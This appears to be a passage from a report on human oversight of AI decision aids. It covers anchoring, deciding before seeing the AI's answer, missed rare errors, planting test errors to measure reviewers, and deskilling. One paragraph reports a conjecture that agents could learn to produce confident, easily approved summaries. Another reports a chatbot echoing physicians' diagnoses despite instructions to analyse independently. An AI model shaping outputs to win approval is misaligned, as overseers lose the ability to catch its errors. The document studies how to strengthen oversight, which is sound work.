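| 999 | 88% to 92% |

Rare, serious errors take the most data to measure. Even if no errors occur, an analyst needs about 60 serious cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three medical imaging settings. The data supported a 5% limit in two settings but did not support a 1% limit in any.

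The analyst should repeat the check for groups that the tool may handle differently, such as families with short records, and whenever the vendor updates the model or the mix of cases changes. The analyst also needs the authority to have a misleading display removed. If an office has too few cases to check a percentage, it would do better to leave the percentage off the screen and tell staff what it knows, such as which kinds of cases nobody has tested the tool on.

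## Whether deciding first and planted test errors keep reviewers alert

Even an accurate display of uncertainty helps only officials who are paying attention. In some experiments, people who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's follow fewer wrong outputs, but they also reject good advice, and their overall accuracy hardly changes. An office can plant known errors among ordinary cases to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. The planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, although the evidence for that comes from people searching images, not checking AI outputs.

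### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a number before forming their own view tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's. For example, an expert who would have said 40% alone would typically settle near 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. Averaging two estimates can be sensible because it often cancels part of the error in each, but the experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this brought them closer to the truth. Time pressure strengthened the AI's influence.

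An official who decides before seeing the AI's figure can't start from it. Recording that first judgement also makes any disagreement visible. Suppose a screener would have opened an investigation but drops the idea after seeing a low score. Without the record, the file wouldn't show that the screener had disagreed. The office can also use these records to count how often the AI changed someone's mind and, where it learns the outcome, to check whether the change was for the better.

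The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They borrowed from medicine the idea of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

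| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs prevented some of the harm from wrong suggestions, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, seemingly because participants did better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. By a rough calculation, with these designs they answered about 67% of the questions where the AI was right correctly, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

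Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). The forcing designs also scored slightly lower for trust and preference, but those gaps could be due to chance. An office that chooses its software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with the version that lets the most errors through.

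Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### When people defend their first answer

Someone who has committed to an answer may then defend it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Nearly all of the gap came from less serious findings. The rates for critical findings were 67% and 65%.

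The radiologists who decided first revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was right about 94% of findings, and the radiologists about 90% or 91% whichever order they used, so those who held firm were often turning down good advice. Hardly anyone acted on the recorded disagreements. An office could instead send each serious disagreement to a second reviewer automatically.

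People are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants gave a first answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching by about 42%, even after the researchers adjusted for whether either answer was right.

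In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing an AI's suggestions. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with the suggestions, compared with 37.2% without them. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%, which suggests that the doctors left a good deal of sound advice unused.

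Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared seeing the AI's diagnosis first with deciding first in a randomised trial of 70 physicians. Physicians who decided first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and the three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial shows what physicians lose when good advice is delayed, but not whether deciding first protects them against bad advice.

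In the same trial, physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently, but its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion. The software can prevent this by sending the chatbot only the case and withholding the chatbot's answer until the physician has decided.

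#### The cost in time

Deciding first took these physicians little extra time. They spent 688 seconds per case, against 631 for the AI-first group, and that gap could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six people who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. Fogliato and colleagues found that their radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image on average in either order.

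Deciding first adds much more work where the AI is supposed to replace some of the reading. A caseworker at the Disclosure and Barring Service would have to read the whole referral before opening the AI summary, which could then serve only as a check. Such an office might require a first judgement only in a random share of cases and in all those where a mistake would be especially serious.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

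A first judgement protects people only if they have something to base it on. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people checked AI answers on unfamiliar subjects: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants estimated the probability of each before seeing the AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time.

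In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions and could question a chatbot freely. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading these did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions where the AI was wrong.

The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to catch mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. After reading the AI's answer, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and some earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. They got 73% right, and the other half got 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI also got 73%.

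On average, participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what people already believe. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem more credible. But online sources may also have been misleading on the questions the AI got wrong, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

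These participants did decide first, but they did so before the research. Their initial guesses were little better than chance, so they had no solid basis for questioning the AI. An official should read the evidence, decide, and only then look at the AI output. If a rule required only a quick answer when the case opened, officials would just be recording hunches.

Working in a better order may not teach a lasting habit either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims, some with an AI that gave its answer first and others with one that presented evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and if anything slightly worse. An office would probably have to keep the step in its software rather than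 rely on staff to continue it on their own.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A reviewer of a good AI system may go days without seeing a mistake, which makes the next one easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

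Experts, too, can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%.

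When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything. Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable, because under the rule in the first section, reviewers should require more evidence when the AI's errors are rarer. It becomes a problem when a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection, as in screening for bombs or cancer.

### Planting known errors

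Because real threats are rare, airports routinely test security screeners with fake ones. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, or shows an X-ray of a bag that does not exist. After the screener responds, the software reveals the test. Screeners therefore see threat images more often, get immediate feedback and build up a detection score.

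Laboratory evidence supports the principle. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that several remedies for the rarity effect failed, but a short burst of frequent targets with feedback worked. It kept people at a better threshold during later stretches when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Showing that airports catch more real weapons as a result is much harder, because real bombs are extremely rare and airports seldom learn what their screeners missed.

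Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also propose planting errors, which they call canaries, in AI outputs, but they do not test the idea. Planted errors differ from the practice with failures described earlier, because the reviewer does not know when one is coming.

The 2007 experiments suggest that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people need before they report a target, rather than how well they tell targets from everything else. If so, planted errors would make reviewers more likely to object to correct outputs as well as wrong ones. When the real error rate is very low, an objection should therefore lead to a second review rather than change the decision by itself.

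#### How many planted cases an office needs

If a reviewer handles 12,000 AI outputs a year and one in 200 is wrong, there are 60 real errors. The office doesn't know which outputs contain them, so it can't tell what share the reviewer catches. Planting known errors lets it estimate that share. The table shows how precise the estimate is for a reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors.

| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible range for the true rate (95% interval) | Ordinary cases containing as many real errors |
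|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 2,000 |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 4,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 20,000 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 40,000 |

An office can learn almost nothing about an individual reviewer from ten planted errors. Fifty give a rough idea, and 100, or about eight a month, give a usable estimate while adding less than 1% to the workload. Planting 100 would also raise the error rate the reviewer encounters from one in 200 to about one in 76.

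The office can then estimate how many real errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors and finds 48 real ones in the year, there were probably about 60 real errors, of which the reviewer missed about 12. Uncertainty in the detection rate alone means the number missed could plausibly be from 7 to 20.

Tracking changes takes more data. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a reviewer's detection rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, the office would need about 290 planted errors before the fall and another 290 after it. Most offices could do this only by pooling results from many reviewers.

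These estimates also assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An office that plants only wrong dates will not learn whether reviewers notice missing pages, so it should base planted errors on mistakes its own system has made. It should also include some cases with correct outputs, as in the tests of training.

#### Keeping planted cases away from real people

The safest test case is a copy of a closed case with invented names, because a decision on it cannot affect anyone. Altering the AI output in a live case is far riskier. Another doctor might open the record, or a child welfare screener might phone a school, before the office reveals that the case was a test.

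The case software should give every planted case a mark that reviewers can't see, block any letter, payment or referral resulting from the case, and reveal the test as soon as the reviewer records a decision. Someone outside the team should keep the list of planted cases and check daily that all of them are accounted for. If the planted item is inside a real case, like a fictitious gun in a real suitcase, the reviewer must check the case again without it. The office must also keep planted cases out of its published statistics and the data developers use to retrain the AI.

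Staff should know that the office plants errors, though not where. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can lose its value once people work towards it. They suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or retraining. If managers use the scores to punish people, reviewers have a reason to look for signs of a planted error, such as an address that does not exist, instead of checking the output.

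### Workload and fading skills

The same authors make the broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little human direction. Agents produce more material than a supervisor can read and ask for approval so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve. Meanwhile, the supervisor does less of the underlying work, loses practice and knows less about the task. This leaves the supervisor poorly prepared for a rare and serious failure.

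Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, tired supervisors' hasty approvals could train agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. This last step is a conjecture, and much of the evidence for the earlier steps comes from programmers' own accounts and studies of other kinds of automation.

A medical study measured lost skill more directly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the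 fall.

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, calls this "never-skilling" and argues that a doctor's reasoning should begin with independent judgement, which AI can then challenge. Even if deciding first does not make today's decisions more accurate, it makes trainees practise the work they will need to know as future reviewers.

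Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to AI as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This argument is weaker for a caseworker who sees one score per file, which is closer to a search result than to a stream of actions. Reading clearer explanations, which some propose as a solution, takes the same attention that a long session wears out. Mitchell and colleagues also argue against expecting better-aligned AI to make close oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated such systems and regulations require oversight now.

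Their remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and an end to targets that reward volume. An office could combine two of these by giving each official a few cases a week with the AI switched off. It could also plant errors to check whether tiredness is a problem. If reviewers caught 80% of them in the first hour of a shift and 60% in the fourth, planting a total of about 80 errors across the team in each of those hours would probably be enough to detect the drop.
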